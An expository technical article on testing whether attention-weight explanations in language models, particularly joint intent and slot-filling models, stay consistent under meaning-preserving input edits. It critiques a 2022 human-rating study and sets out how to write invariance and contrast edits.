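# Testing whether attention-based explanations stay the same when the input is slightly edited

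## Attention weights, explanations and what robustness means

Many neural networks that process language use an operation called attention, which takes a weighted average of the internal representations of the input's tokens (words or pieces of words). The weights in that average are the attention weights. Each token has one, none are negative, and they sum to 1. Anyone who can run the model and inspect its internals can read these weights, and for about a decade researchers have displayed them as a reason for the model's output, usually by shading the words of the input. Such a display, or a ranking of tokens by weight, is an attention-based explanation.

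It seems fair to expect an attention-based explanation to stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. If a model handles requests for flights to Boston and New York in the same way, but the attention display highlights quite different words in each, the display looks suspect. To test for this, researchers edit the input slightly, compare the two displays by calculation or by asking people, and interpret the difference. Most direct tests of attention date from 2019 to 2022 and used small text classifiers and slot-filling models. The large generative models of 2026 compute attention in more places and in more varied ways, so it is less obvious what to compare.

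### From scores to weights

The usual form of the operation comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Each token supplies three vectors (lists of numbers), which the model computes with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the model takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It then divides by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key. The result is a score. The division is there because dot products grow with the length of the vectors: if the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance dₖ. A function named softmax turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into attention weights:

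wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The output for that token is the weighted average w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole computation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Some models, particularly older ones, compute the scores with a small neural network instead of a dot product, but the softmax and the averaging are the same.

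Suppose the input is "to New York" and the model is updating "York". The keys have length 4, and the dot products with "to", "New" and "York" are 0, 2 and 4. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives scores of 0, 1 and 2. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the values were single numbers, say 10, 20 and 30, the output would be about 25.8.

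"York" has two thirds of the weight here. If its value had been 0 instead of 30, it would have had the same weight but added nothing to the sum, so a token's weight sets its share in the average but doesn't determine how much it matters to the result. The weights also depend on each other because they sum to 1. Adding a fourth token with a score of 1 would lower the weight of "York" from 0.67 to 0.53, although nothing about "York" had changed. A rephrasing that only adds a word can therefore lower every existing weight.

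### What "the attention" refers to

People use the term "attention-based explanation" for objects of very different sizes. The smallest is a single list of weights over the input. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studies classifiers that produce such a list. A recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces one internal vector hₜ for each of the T words. The model scores each vector against one query, applies the softmax to get weights α₁, …, α_T, and computes its prediction from the sum of the αₜhₜ. The reader sees one copy of the text, with darker shading for heavier weights. In a negative film review, for instance, the word "waste" may stand out. The shading is easy to read but slightly misleading about location, because each hₜ also contains a summary of the neighbouring words, so the weight on "waste" is partly weight on its surroundings.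 *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) discusses this problem in its review of the field.

Slot filling needs more than one list. It is the part of a voice assistant or booking system that picks out of a request the pieces of information the system must have before it can act. Each piece is a slot. It has a slot type, such as destination city, and a slot value, the words that fill it. Gunaratna, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Slot Type Attentions to Improve Joint Intent Detection and Slot Filling*, use the request "Find a flight from Los Angeles to New York". The model has to recognise the intent, FindFlight, and give every word a label:

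| Find | a | flight | from | Los | Angeles | to | New | York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | O | O | O | B-origin | I-origin | O | B-destination | I-destination |

B marks the first word of a slot value, I marks a word that continues it, and O marks a word outside any slot. The model labels every word, so an explanation has to be tied to a particular word's label.

Gunaratna and colleagues therefore built a model with a separate table of attention weights for each slot type. They trained each table together with a yes-or-no classifier that decides whether each word belongs to that type. Each table has a row for every token the model labels and a column for every token that can receive weight, and each row sums to 1. The nine words above give 81 weights per slot type, or 324 across origin, destination, time and O, which is treated as a type of its own. The reader picks a slot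 type and a word and sees where that row's weight lies. In one of their examples, "monday morning i would like to fly from columbus to indianapolis", the table for the arrival city has a marked weight on "columbus" in the row for "indianapolis". The table for airport name, a slot type absent from the request, is uniformly faint.

A transformer produces many more tables, and nobody has assigned them to slot types. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. The original transformer had 8 heads in each of the 6 layers that read the input, which makes 48 tables per sentence. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) examines GPT-2 and the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, among other models. GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, and the Llama model has 28 layers of 24 heads, which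 makes 672 tables. In generative models like these, a token can place weight only on itself and earlier tokens.

Readers won't look through 672 tables, so the display may contain one head, an average over many, or a quantity computed from all the layers together. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes tools and methods of each sort, including one that treats attention as a flow through the network and agrees better with other measures of importance than the raw weights do. The choice matters because heads differ. Work summarised in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that some heads in BERT, an older transformer from Google, attend at a fixed distance or follow a particular grammatical relation, and that no single head captures several relations. Gunaratna and colleagues argue that BERT's heads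 cannot explain slot labels at all, because nothing in its training ties a head to a slot type. Averaging has a different problem, called the "attention sink", in which a disproportionate share of the weight goes to the first few tokens whatever they mean.

Some current models depart from the formula. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) describes the DeepSeek-V4 family as mixing two compressed forms of attention, so a map from such a model may not have the simple token-by-token layout. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists Olala v1.0 Mini, a small model from November 2026 in which 29 of the 36 layers are Mamba-3 layers. These layers carry a running state forward and have no attention weights to display.

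### Faithfulness, plausibility and robustness

Vaswani and colleagues mentioned as a side benefit that attention might make models more interpretable. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, class attention heat-maps as local explanations, meaning accounts of one particular output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often confuse two standards for judging explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. For example, one reader may find the weight on "columbus" in the row for "indianapolis" sensible, since a destination is the other city in a pair, and another may find it odd, but neither reaction shows what the model did with "columbus".

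Robustness is the property that an explanation changes little under meaning-preserving edits that leave the prediction unchanged. A meaning-preserving edit is a change to the input that should leave both the correct output and the reasons for it as they were. An early formal version comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, who worked with images and tables of data. Write f(x) for the explanation of input x, as a list of numbers. Among the inputs x′ close to x, find the one that makes this ratio largest:

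‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

A large ratio means that a small change in the input produced a large change in the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give no ideal value and use the ratio only to compare methods. The denominator is hard to define for text because changing "New York" to "Boston" has no definite size, and Jacovi and Goldberg note that discrete inputs make such measures hard to apply. Tests on text use a meaning-preserving edit in place of the small change, and somebody has to judge whether the edit preserves the meaning.

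An explanation can have any one of these properties and lack the other two. *ExSum* (2022) gives an example with a decision tree, a model that sends each input down a series of branches. Two inputs are identical except for one feature, which is 2.99 in one and 3.01 in the other, and the tree's first split falls between these values. The inputs go down different branches, where the model is likely to use quite different features. Even if both inputs get the same prediction, a faithful explanation must differ between them, so it is not robust. It probably would not convince a person who saw the two versions side by side, either. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of such properties, reports that users expect explanations to be stable under minor changes and trust them more when they are.

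An explanation can be plausible without being faithful or robust. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The content words look reasonable, and people would even perform better with this system because a silly-looking explanation would warn them of a mistake. But the highlights have no connection with the model's computation, and a slight edit to the input would produce a new random set. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on gender-biased data while penalising attention on words such as pronouns. The classifiers kept using those words, but the attention maps no longer showed them, and users wrongly believed the models were unbiased.

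Robustness is the easiest of the three to obtain by itself. A display that always shades the first word of the request will stay the same after every later edit, but it will convince nobody and will not show how the model found the destination. The attention sink makes this a practical problem, since two averaged maps from a large model may look alike mainly because the same opening tokens receive much of the weight in both.

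Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace concluded that they largely do not, because very different weights can accompany the same prediction, so no single set can be identified as the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention is offered as one of several possible explanations, and that the answer depends on whether the goal is plausibility or faithfulness. In 2022, Bibal and colleagues found that the answer also depends on the task. The question is still open. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which covers predicting the laws relevant to a legal case, repeats Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence and presents attention weights over sentences as useful explanations. Dangal and Shakya, working with small generative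 models, conclude that average attention is largely descriptive and does not itself determine how well a model retrieves information from its context.

### The assumption behind the tests

A robustness test can be evidence about faithfulness only under what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption. This is the assumption that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. "Reasoning" here can simply mean the computation that leads from input to output. They derive the rule that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. They present the assumption as implicit in other researchers' tests and leave evaluating it to later work.

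A tester can observe that two inputs are similar and that their outputs agree. The assumption adds that the model reasoned similarly on both, and the decision tree is a counterexample. It is safer to say that similar inputs with the same output should have similar explanations if the model reasons similarly on them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already asked whether an explanation should be robust when the model is not, and they thought the answer depended on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model will want an exact trace, including any erratic behavior, while someone trying to understand what the model has learned about the world will want the features it uses consistently. The second person might reasonably require the explanation to be more stable than the model.

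Even where the assumption holds, one suitable pair of inputs can count against an explanation method, whereas showing that the method is faithful would take a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them. Jacovi and Goldberg think such refutations are too easy to find, since every explanation simplifies and must be wrong somewhere. They would rather judge faithfulness by degree, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs.

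Much also depends on what counts as similar. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), which deals with image classifiers, requires that the inputs be at most ρ apart and that the model's raw score for the predicted class change by at most δ. The score limit is stricter than requiring the same label. A classifier can drop from near certainty to a narrow preference without changing its label, and a changed explanation would then be unsurprising. Slot filling adds a complication, because replacing "New York" with "Boston" turns two destination labels into one and changes the slot value. The output is the same only in that the model still correctly locates an origin and a destination in the edited request.

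## A complete test on a slot-filling model, step by step

In 2022, Gunaratna and colleagues at Samsung Research America made edits of this kind and asked people to compare the attention displays before and after. The experiment fills a few paragraphs of a paper mostly about accuracy, but it contains every step of a robustness test, from the model to a conclusion. The researchers conclude that the weights can support trustworthy explanations, though the ratings show only that the displays changed little.

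### How the model produces its tables

The model computes its slot-type tables, and then the labels, in five steps:

1. BERT converts each token of the request into a vector that also reflects the surrounding words. It produces one further vector for the whole request, from which a classifier computes a score for every possible intent.
2. The model attaches the intent scores to each token's vector and runs an ordinary self-attention over the result, so that later steps can make use of the likely intent.
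3. For each slot type t, three learned matrices turn the token vectors into queries Qₜ, keys Kₜ and values Vₜ, each 32 numbers long. The table for that type is Aₜ = softmax(QₜKₜᵀ / √32), and the weighted averages are Hₜ = AₜVₜ, with one row per token.
4. A binary classifier turns each row of Hₜ into a single score, gₜ = Hₜwₜ + bₜ. A high score means that the token probably belongs to type t.
5. A second attention operation, the cross-attention, mixes the binary scores of all the tokens and types. The model adds the result to BERT's original token vectors, and the final slot classifier computes the B, I and O labels from the sum.

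Training minimises the errors in the intent, the final labels and the binary scores together, giving each equal weight. The correct binary answers come automatically from the existing labels. In "Find a flight from Los Angeles to New York", the answers for the destination type are 1 for "New" and "York" and 0 for the other seven words. The labels don't mark where the attention should fall, so the model learns whichever attention weights help it get the binary answers right.

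Gunaratna and colleagues think this supervision is essential. They trained a second version without the binary objective and showed its tables for three slot types next to the full model's. They judged that only the full model's tables showed proper patterns, and that without supervision nothing guarantees the weights will be meaningful.

They offer the tables as explanations because the model computes each binary score directly from the weighted average in the corresponding row, then uses the scores in the final classifier. But a row explains its binary score better than it explains the label the user sees. The cross-attention mixes a token's scores with those of every other token, and the final classifier also receives BERT's own vector for the token directly.

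### The edits and the ratings

The requests came from two standard collections. ATIS contains questions about flights, and SNIPS contains commands and questions for a voice assistant on topics such as music, films and the weather. Gunaratna and colleagues picked 20 requests at random from each collection and edited every request six times, twice by changing only slot values, twice by changing only the wording and twice by changing both. This gave 120 edits per collection. For each request, they also picked one of its slot types at random and compared the attention for that type before and after each edit.

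One ATIS request was "does flight dl 1083 from philadelphia to denver fly on saturdays", and the slot type shown was the flight number.

| Kind of edit | What changed | Did the flight number change? |
|---|---|---|
| Slot values | "dl" became "ua" | No |
| Slot values | "dl 1083" became "ua 452", "denver" became "dayton" | Yes |
| Wording | "does" dropped | No |
| Wording | "does" dropped, "fly" became "operate" | No |
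| Both | "does" dropped, "dl" became "ua", "fly" became "operate" | No |
| Both | The same, and "philadelphia" became "san jose", "saturdays" became "mondays" | No |

Only one of the six edits changes the slot whose attention is shown. Gunaratna and colleagues print 18 edits to four requests, and by this report's count, 5 of them change the value of the displayed slot. The other 13 change another part of the request. These are reasonable tests, but they are probably easier to pass than a new value in the displayed slot. If the printed examples are typical, the hardest cases were a minority of the 240.

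The random draw also limits coverage to at most 20 slot types per collection, because it takes twenty requests with one slot type each. *Bi-directional Joint Neural Networks for Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (2022) counts 66 slot types in ATIS's flight intent alone.

Two judges rated consistency, meaning how alike two attention displays look, on a 3-point scale: 3 for "exactly same", 2 for similarity with some overlap, and 1 for no overlap. They must have compared the overall patterns rather than taken "exactly same" literally, because an edit can change the size of the attention table. For example, changing "Play some rock music on Youtube" to "can you play some rock music on Youtube" adds two tokens, so the new table has extra rows and columns and its weights have to be distributed differently. The middle rating covers a wide range, from displays that nearly match to displays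 that barely overlap.

The ratings added up to 344 out of a possible 360 for ATIS and 354 out of 360 for SNIPS.

### What the totals allow

As percentages of the maximum, these totals are 95.6% for ATIS and 98.3% for SNIPS. Both are slightly inflated because the scale starts at 1, so 120 complete failures would still score 120. Subtracting 120 from both the total and the maximum gives 224/240 (93.3%) for ATIS and 234/240 (97.5%) for SNIPS.

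Gunaratna and colleagues give no individual ratings, but the totals limit how many edits could have been rated below "exactly same". The ATIS total was 16 points below the maximum, and the SNIPS total was 6 below. If each edit received a single whole-number rating, it lost 0, 1 or 2 points. The 16 points lost on ATIS could then come from sixteen edits rated 2, eight edits rated 1, or a mixture, so between 8 and 16 edits were rated below "exactly same". For SNIPS the range is 3 to 6. Eight ATIS displays with no overlap would be more worrying than sixteen with partial overlap, but both would give the same total.

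It isn't clear how two judges produced these numbers. A maximum of 360 allows only one rating per edit, so the judges may have divided the edits between them or agreed on joint ratings, or the researchers may have averaged the two judges' ratings. Averaging would allow half points, in which case up to 32 ATIS edits and 12 SNIPS edits could have been imperfect.

The lost points may also have been concentrated in one kind of edit or in a few requests. Each kind accounts for 40 of the 120 edits in a collection. If all 16 points lost on ATIS came from edits that changed both slot values and wording, that kind would have scored 104 out of 120 points, which is 80% after the same rescaling, and the other two kinds would have received full marks. The six edits of one request can lose 12 points between them, so two requests could account for all 16.

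The realistic floor of the scale is also uncertain, because nobody measured it. "No overlap" is a strong description for two tables of weights over short sentences that share most of their words, so judges might well give a 2 to displays that have little to do with each other. If unrelated pairs typically got a 2, the floor would be 240 rather than 120, and the rescaled scores would be 86.7% and 95%, which would still be high.

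### The entropy check

Two numerical checks accompany the human test. The first uses entropy, which measures how evenly a set of weights is spread. Gunaratna and colleagues took the attention weights for a slot type as one list, divided each by the total to get proportions Pᵢ, and computed −Σ Pᵢ log₂ Pᵢ. Low entropy means a few weights stand out. As they expected, entropy was lower for slot types present in a request than for absent ones, with values of 6.12 against 6.19 on SNIPS and 6.31 against 6.40 on ATIS.

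Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equal weights that would have the same entropy. The SNIPS figures correspond to about 69 and 73 equal weights, and the ATIS figures to about 80 and 85, so the tables for slot types that are present are 5 or 6% more concentrated. The gap is wider among the heaviest weights. For the top 5% on ATIS, the entropies are 2.46 and 2.76, or about 5.5 and 6.8 equal weights. Gunaratna and colleagues report averages without a measure of spread, so it is hard to know how often the difference would appear in a single request.

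This is fair evidence that the display distinguishes slot types that occur from those that don't. It is weak evidence for anything else, partly because the design makes the result likely. If every weight in a table were equal, each row of Hₜ would be the same average, and every token would get the same binary score. That is acceptable for an absent slot type, because every correct answer is 0. When a type is present, the scores have to differ between tokens, so the weights can't all be equal. Training on the binary answers would therefore make the entropies differ between present and absent types, whether or not the final slot classifier used the tables.

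Entropy also doesn't depend on which words get the weight. If an edit moved all the weight from "columbus" to "monday", the entropy could stay the same, so the check doesn't support the claim that displays stay the same after edits.

### The check with uniform attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed the second check as a preliminary test, which is to train the model with all attention weights fixed to be equal and see whether it performs worse. If it doesn't, they argued, the task doesn't need attention and the weights aren't worth offering as an explanation. Gunaratna and colleagues applied this check to their slot-type tables and also removed parts of the model.

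| Version of the model | Slot score, SNIPS | Slot score, ATIS |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 97.24 | 96.20 |
| Slot-type attention frozen to uniform | 96.88 | 95.78 |
| Slot-type tables and binary classifiers removed | 96.77 | 96.00 |
| Cross-attention removed | 96.57 | 95.76 |

Freezing the weights lowered the score by 0.36 points on SNIPS and 0.42 on ATIS. Gunaratna and colleagues infer that the weights represent "important and meaningful features". But when uniform attention lowered the score on a set of news articles from 96.4 to 96.0 in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments, they set that dataset aside as one where attention wasn't needed. They called a film-review dataset borderline after a drop from 83.1 to 82.2. Scores near 100 have little room to fall, so it may be fairer to compare how far each score falls short of 100. Freezing increased that shortfall by about 13% on SNIPS and 11%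 on ATIS, and uniform attention increased it by about 11% on the news articles.

The drops might partly be chance, since training the same model twice gives slightly different scores. *Simple, Fast, Accurate Intent Classification and Slot Labeling for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019) notes that most work on these two collections had not reported averages over repeated runs, and Gunaratna and colleagues also give a single figure for each version. For a plain BERT model on SNIPS, *Compositional Generalization in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) gives a score of 96.57 with a spread of 0.16. A drop of 0.36 is a little over twice that spread, so it is probably real. The same paper gives a much smaller spread for ATIS, 0.02, but its ATIS scores are around two points higher than usual, which suggests a different scoring method.

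The small drop is more informative in light of the equations, because uniform weights prevent the slot-type part of the model from helping to locate slots. "Find" and "York" get identical binary scores for every slot type, and the cross-attention then adds the same vector to every token. At most, that vector can indicate that the request contains a destination somewhere. The final classifier still reached 96.88 on SNIPS, so it could find nearly all the slots from BERT's vectors alone. On ATIS, the frozen version did worse than the version with no slot-type tables, so some of the 0.42-point drop may come from harm done by a useless component. The working component added only 0.20 points there.

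Despite these results, the full model may still use its tables. As *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) points out about a similar comparison, a network trained with frozen attention can learn to solve the task another way. The check therefore measures whether some model can do without the weights, not whether this one does. Changing the weights of the trained model would be a more direct test. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports tests in which researchers replaced a classifier's trained weights with shuffled or uniform ones. How much the predictions worsened depended on the training objective, even among models that scored similarly with their original weights. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how much a model depends on its attention, and Gunaratna and colleagues report no such replacement test on their model.

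### How far "trustworthy" goes

The conclusion is stated most strongly in a figure caption, where the displays are "consistent across modifications, hence, trustworthy". The main text more cautiously calls the weights "a means for trustworthy explanations". The claim of consistency is well supported within its limits. If weight had jumped to unrelated words whenever someone wrote "operate" for "fly", totals of 344 and 354 would have been very unlikely. The inference from consistency to trustworthiness is weaker, because consistency is a matter of robustness, and a reader who trusts an explanation is usually relying on its faithfulness.

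Several omissions make even the consistency result harder to interpret:

- There is no figure for agreement between the two judges. If they divided the edits between them, no such figure could exist.
- Gunaratna and colleagues do not say who the judges were, whether they knew what the study hoped to find, or whether they knew which display belonged to the original request.
- The judges apparently saw no unrelated pairs. A reference comparison, which is the same measurement made where high or low similarity is already expected, would have shown what score two requests get when their displays ought to differ.
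- There is no numerical distance between the tables before and after an edit, although the researchers had all the weights and could have calculated one.
- They do not report whether the model labelled the edited requests correctly. Simple rewordings can make slot-filling models perform worse even when the meaning stays the same, as *NATURE*, a set of such rewordings for testing these models, demonstrates. If some labels changed, the displays for those edits should perhaps have changed too.

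The missing reference comparison matters most, because the supervision alone could produce much of the similarity. After training, the matrices that produce a slot type's table are fixed, having been fitted to one yes-or-no question over thousands of requests, many of which follow the same few patterns. BERT should give "denver" and "dayton" similar vectors when they appear in the same place in a sentence, so their queries and keys will be similar, and so will the weights. Gunaratna and colleagues would presumably accept this, since they designed the model to learn a pattern for each slot type.

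The tables would be just as consistent in a model whose final slot classifier ignored the binary scores completely, because the binary objective trains them directly. The judges could not tell that the displays in such a model had nothing to do with the final labels. Only the accuracy checks give evidence on whether the classifier uses the scores, and they suggest that the scores make a modest contribution.

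Each slot type may also have something close to a fixed template. If two unrelated requests that both mention a flight number produced displays rated "exactly same", a reader could learn the slot type from the display but very little about the request. The researchers could have settled this by showing the judges such pairs, or by having them rate the version trained without the binary objective, which had already been built. If that version's tables had been equally stable, stability could not be a sign that the weights are meaningful. If they had scored much lower, that would be good evidence that the supervision causes the consistency, but not that the final labels depend on it.

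### Later work on slot filling

No repetition of the human test appears to have been published. Three of the four researchers returned to the model a year later in *Explainable and Accurate Natural Language Understanding for Voice Assistants and Beyond* (Gunaratna, Srinivasan and Jin, 2023). They added attention tables for intents and tried the method on named-entity recognition and sentiment, but they evaluated the explanations only by entropy and example displays. The entropy gap was clear for intents (2.91 against 3.54 on SNIPS) but almost vanished for sentiment (4.423 against 4.428), which they attributed to sentiment having only two classes. The slot entropies for complete tables match those of the 2022 paper to four decimal places, although the model had changed and the figures for the heaviest weights are different. They don't explain the match, so the matching values are hard to count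 as a second measurement.

Other researchers have mostly asked different questions. *A Multi-Grained Self-Interpretable Symbolic-Neural Model For Single/Multi-Labeled Text Classification* (2023) describes a test in which models learn which slots a request contains without being told where they are. The words with the highest attention scores, or the highest scores on another measure of importance, are then compared with the human answer, without any edits to the input. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Interpretation of Tagging*, built an interactive tool for inspecting slot-filling models. They used gradient-based scores, which measure how sensitive an output is to each token, and evaluated the tool through case studies and expert interviews.

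The meaning of "explainable" has also shifted. *Towards Explainable Joint Models via Information Theory for Multiple Intent Detection* (Zhuang, Cheng and Zou, 2024) uses it for a model whose design follows from a theory of how much information intents and slots carry about each other, rather than for a display of which words mattered. *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* (Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya, 2025) reports that there has been little research on explanations for intent classification, the companion task to slot filling, because suitable benchmark data did not exist.

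Attention maps are still in use. *A Generative Model for Joint Multiple Intent Detection and Slot Filling* (2026) describes a model that generates labels one at a time and reuses the attention maps of earlier labels when computing later ones. The map for the intent PlayMusic, for example, highlights "play" and the song title "Got The Time", which helps the model find the words that fill the slots. The model uses these maps to improve its predictions, so an edit to the input that shifted one map could change the labels that follow.

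## Writing the edits: slot changes, rephrasings and contrast cases

None of the edits that Gunaratna and colleagues made should have changed the attention display, but a test set also needs edits that should change it. The tester should write down how each edit should affect the display before looking at any attention weights, since almost any shift can seem reasonable afterwards.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) makes the same division for predictions. Its CheckList method, which borrows from software testing, has invariance tests, where an edit should leave the prediction unchanged, and directional tests, where an edit should move the prediction in a stated direction. For example, changing a place name in a tweet about an airline shouldn't change the predicted sentiment, and adding "You are lame." shouldn't make it more positive. The same division applies to explanations,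 with the attention display in place of the prediction.

### One request, edited in every way

For the earlier request "monday morning i would like to fly from columbus to indianapolis", the explanation to test could be the row for "indianapolis" in the arrival-city table, where "columbus" had noticeable weight.

| Edit | Edited request | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New value, displayed slot | monday morning i would like to fly from columbus to pittsburgh | Wording, word order, slot types |
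| New value, another slot | monday morning i would like to fly from denver to indianapolis | The same, and the arrival city |
| Synonym | monday morning i would like to travel from columbus to indianapolis | Slot values, word order, number of words |
| Rephrasing | i need a flight to indianapolis from columbus on monday morning | Slot values and types |
| New value and rephrasing | i need a flight to pittsburgh from columbus on monday morning | Slot types |
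| Typo | monday morning i woudl like to fly from columbus to indianapolis | Intended words, word order |
| Filler | okay so monday morning i would like to fly from columbus to indianapolis | Every original word, in order |
| Contrast: cities exchanged | monday morning i would like to fly from indianapolis to columbus | The set of words, the sentence pattern |
| Contrast: prepositions exchanged | monday morning i would like to fly to columbus from indianapolis | The set of words, the position of each city |
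| Contrast: slot removed | monday morning i would like to fly from columbus | The other slots |

After "indianapolis" is changed to "pittsburgh", the new city's row should look like the old one. If the weight moves from "columbus" to "fly", the table is probably responding to the particular city name. That may be a flaw in the explanation, or it may accurately reflect a model that recognises some cities by name and others by context. Changing "columbus" to "denver" tests something different, because it replaces the word that had the weight. If "denver" gets the weight instead, the weight was tied to the origin's role in the sentence, but if the weight scatters, the row depended on something about the name "columbus".

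Changing "fly" to "travel" replaces one word that isn't in any slot, so a shift in the attention weights would mean that they depend on the choice of verb. A full rephrasing is closer to what users do, but it changes vocabulary, length and word order at once, and a shift could come from any of them. Using a new city as well adds another possible cause, so the combined edit is mainly useful alongside the separate ones. If the weights shift only when both edits are made together, the two edits interact.

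People reading the request would ignore "woudl" and "okay so", which suggests that if the display shifts after either edit, it depends on details of form. But a model may have to split an unfamiliar spelling into several tokens, and it is then processing a different input. Some studies also replace words with a mask marker, which removes information and so doesn't preserve meaning. *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma, 2024) found that masking typically reduced both accuracy and the explanations' agreement with human annotations more than synonyms or keyboard slips did.

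### Contrast edits

A contrast edit can be as small as swapping two place names. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) compares "flights from New York to Florida" with "flights from Florida to New York", which has the same words but a different meaning. The rephrasing "flights to Florida from NYC" keeps the original meaning.

The two contrast edits that reverse the Columbus trip describe the same new journey, but the second is more useful. In the first, "from indianapolis to columbus", the cities swap places. If the arrival-city table works by role, the last word still has its weight on the city before it, so the map keeps its shape and only the words on it change. Neither a judge comparing shapes nor a calculation comparing weights position by position will show a difference. In the second, "to columbus from indianapolis", the cities stay where they were and the destination is now the earlier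 one. The weight should move to a different row and column, which people can see.

Deleting "to indianapolis" removes the arrival city, so the arrival-city table should fade, as the table for the absent airport name did in the original request. Deleting "monday morning" also changes the request, but presumably not how the model finds the destination, so for the arrival-city table it is closer to a meaning-preserving edit. Whether an edit is a contrast case therefore depends on which slot's attention the tester displays.

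Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that a dataset's creators write such edits by hand, typically so that the correct label changes. They advise against consulting a model while writing, because this would bias the edits towards that model's weaknesses. For the same reason, people writing edits for an attention test should not consult the attention weights. (Algorithms that search for worst-case edits are exceptions by design.) Gardner and colleagues also warn that contrast sets can reveal a model's failure but can't confirm its success. Similarly, a test that detects a missing slot might still fail to detect a subtler change, so some contrast edits should alter no more words than the meaning-preserving edits do.

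### Checking each edit

An edit that accidentally changes the meaning can make a stable explanation look unstable. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which tests question-answering models on paraphrases, counts a wrong answer as a robustness failure only if a separate check has first found the paraphrase equivalent to the original. The same rule suits attention tests, although every available check misses some edits that change the meaning.

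A tester can first check whether the original labels still fit the edited request. If "florida" replaces "indianapolis", the city label is wrong because Florida is a state. For *NATURE*, 14 researchers judged whether the original labels were still reasonable for 120 edited requests. They accepted about 94% of the slot labels, close to the rates for unedited requests (94% in one group of judges and 97% in the other). They accepted only 86% to 89% of the intent labels, compared with about 97.5% for unedited requests. One edit turned "add tune to sxsw fresh playlist" into "play tune to sxsw fresh playlist", which keeps the slots but changes the command. A check of slot labels alone would not catch this, nor would it catch the changed meaning of "i would hate to fly from columbus to indianapolis".

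The model's prediction should also stay the same, but it can stay the same because the model missed a change in meaning. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) describes a model that often keeps its positive label when "The movie was good and entertaining" becomes "The movie was not good and entertaining".

This check also removes far more of some edits than of others. One BERT-based model in *NATURE* got the intent and every slot right for 86.2% of ATIS requests. Replacing names, places and numbers lowered this to 84.6%, and swapping neighbouring letters lowered it to 51.0%. So at most 59% of the requests the model handled correctly could pass the check after the letter swaps, and these are presumably the ones on which it is most stable. A tester should report how many pairs the check removed for each type of edit.

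People can judge directly whether an edit preserves meaning, if the tester asks them that question. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argue that people may call two texts "similar" merely because they differ by only a few words. So they asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and they suggest requiring an average of 4. Edits from two programs that swap in synonyms to fool a classifier averaged 3.28 and 2.70. One of these edits changed a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

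Judges also disagree with each other. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had two people assess 4,452 paraphrases written by language models, with a third breaking ties. On synonym edits, the two agreed only slightly more than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.161 for one model's edits and 0.225 for the other's. One judge accepted a change from "missed a lot of work" to "avoided a lot of work", and the other rejected it. Zhang and colleagues used five judges per pair and kept only the pairs on which at least four agreed.

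Human checking is expensive, so many testers use sentence embeddings. A model turns each sentence into a vector, and the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. This score tends to follow wording more closely than meaning. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), an instruction to withhold a study drug and one to administer it scored 0.96. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, while a faithful rewrite may change nearly every word, and Frias found no single cut-off that worked well. The strongest embedding models were much better at telling reversals from paraphrases when both shared equally many words with the original, so they do capture some of the meaning, but a fixed threshold makes poor use of it.

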